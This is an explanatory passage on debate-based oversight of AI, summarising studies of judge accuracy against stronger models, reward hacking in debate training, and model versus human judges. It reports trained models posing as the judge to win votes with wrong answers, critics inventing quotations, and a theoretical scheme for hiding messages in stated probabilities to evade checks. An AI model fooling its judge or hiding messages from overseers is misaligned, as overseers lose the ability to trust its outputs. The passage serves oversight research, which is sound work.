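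A judge also has to keep up as the overseen AI becomes stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games between models of different general ability, measured with Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead in a game corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. They estimated that oversight of a model with a 400-point lead in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one.

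On most question sets, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters had no more success against them. This is encouraging because a developer could improve the judge without giving the debaters a matching advantage. But a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, so 51.7% accuracy would be a poor basis for trusting a much stronger AI.

### Debaters who train against the judge

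A debater in training has many chances to find the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. Without debate, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. The model soon learned to win votes with wrong answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks in which it posed as the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

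In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the votes the solution didn't win. This kept the solver from developing the same tricks. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed high as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the fallible judge and training on the true answers. But training took longer, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used half of each batch to train the critic.

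In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long ones. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words, which can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think current models will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the critic learned from its reward to attack them anyway.

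When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate can evidently improve an AI's answers even when the debates are poor. Researchers can check answers in mathematics, but persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect in a policy report. These short exchanges also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

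### What an honest winner can give away

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still learn things that the debate wasn't supposed to convey. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that when Alice states the probability of each step, she can pass on a hidden message by biasing her figures too slightly for Bob to dispute.

In the stable case that requires more than 19 million human answers, the judge rejects a figure only if it is wrong by at least about 0.17 percentage points. If the debate has a million steps, each with an even chance of a "yes", Alice could send one message by stating 50.1% every time and the opposite message by stating 49.9%. The judge would almost certainly accept either figure if it were challenged.

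The protocol draws a "yes" or "no" at each step according to her figure. The transcript would contain about 501,000 yeses in the first case and 499,000 in the second, with random variation of around 500. Anyone who knew the code could read the message correctly about 98% of the time by counting the yeses. Holland and colleagues' result is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether today's models would do this. But if one did, a developer who checked only the verdicts would miss the message.

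### Does a model's verdict stand in for the person's?

A modelled overseer can score highly for accuracy and still give different verdicts from Hugh. Rahman and colleagues gave some of their model judges personas with human-like backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help to supervise advanced AI. But a model that is more accurate than Hugh must disagree with him on some claims. Equally accurate judges can also disagree often. If two judges are each right on 70% of claims and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 58%.

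People and models can respond differently to the same debates. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a correct general belief about each topic in half of the trials and a mistaken one in the other half, roughly matching the split among their human judges. People moved 16 percentage points towards the truth after a debate, while Claude's accuracy fell slightly, from 52.3% to 50.8%. When Claude started from a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started from a mistaken belief, so the result depends heavily on which model is the judge.

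Running more copies of the judge takes little compute, but it may not help. Voting made groups of people more accurate, but it didn't reliably improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When three copies discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone held the wrong answer. Panels of seven judges from five different models benefited from discussion, but a developer who wants Hugh's judgement can't simply replace some of the copies with models of other people.

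Results with model judges are most likely to carry over to people when both lack the same information and either could check the decisive evidence, such as quotations from a story. Khan and colleagues found large gains for both kinds of judge in that setting. The results are a weaker guide when the model already knows the subject or when the verdict depends on the judge's earlier beliefs. Trained debaters also learn whatever works on the judge they face, and that might differ between a model and a person. Hugh might dismiss a solution that pretends to be the judge, even if it works on Flash Lite, and might be persuaded by something that Flash Lite would reject.

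Models can differ sharply from experts, as they did on research proposals, so the direct test is to show Hugh and his model the same debates and count how often their verdicts match. The debates could come from Hugh's random audits. To estimate the rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points, he would have to judge about 385 debates, which would take around 70 hours at 11 minutes each. He would need to repeat the test after the debaters had trained further against the model.
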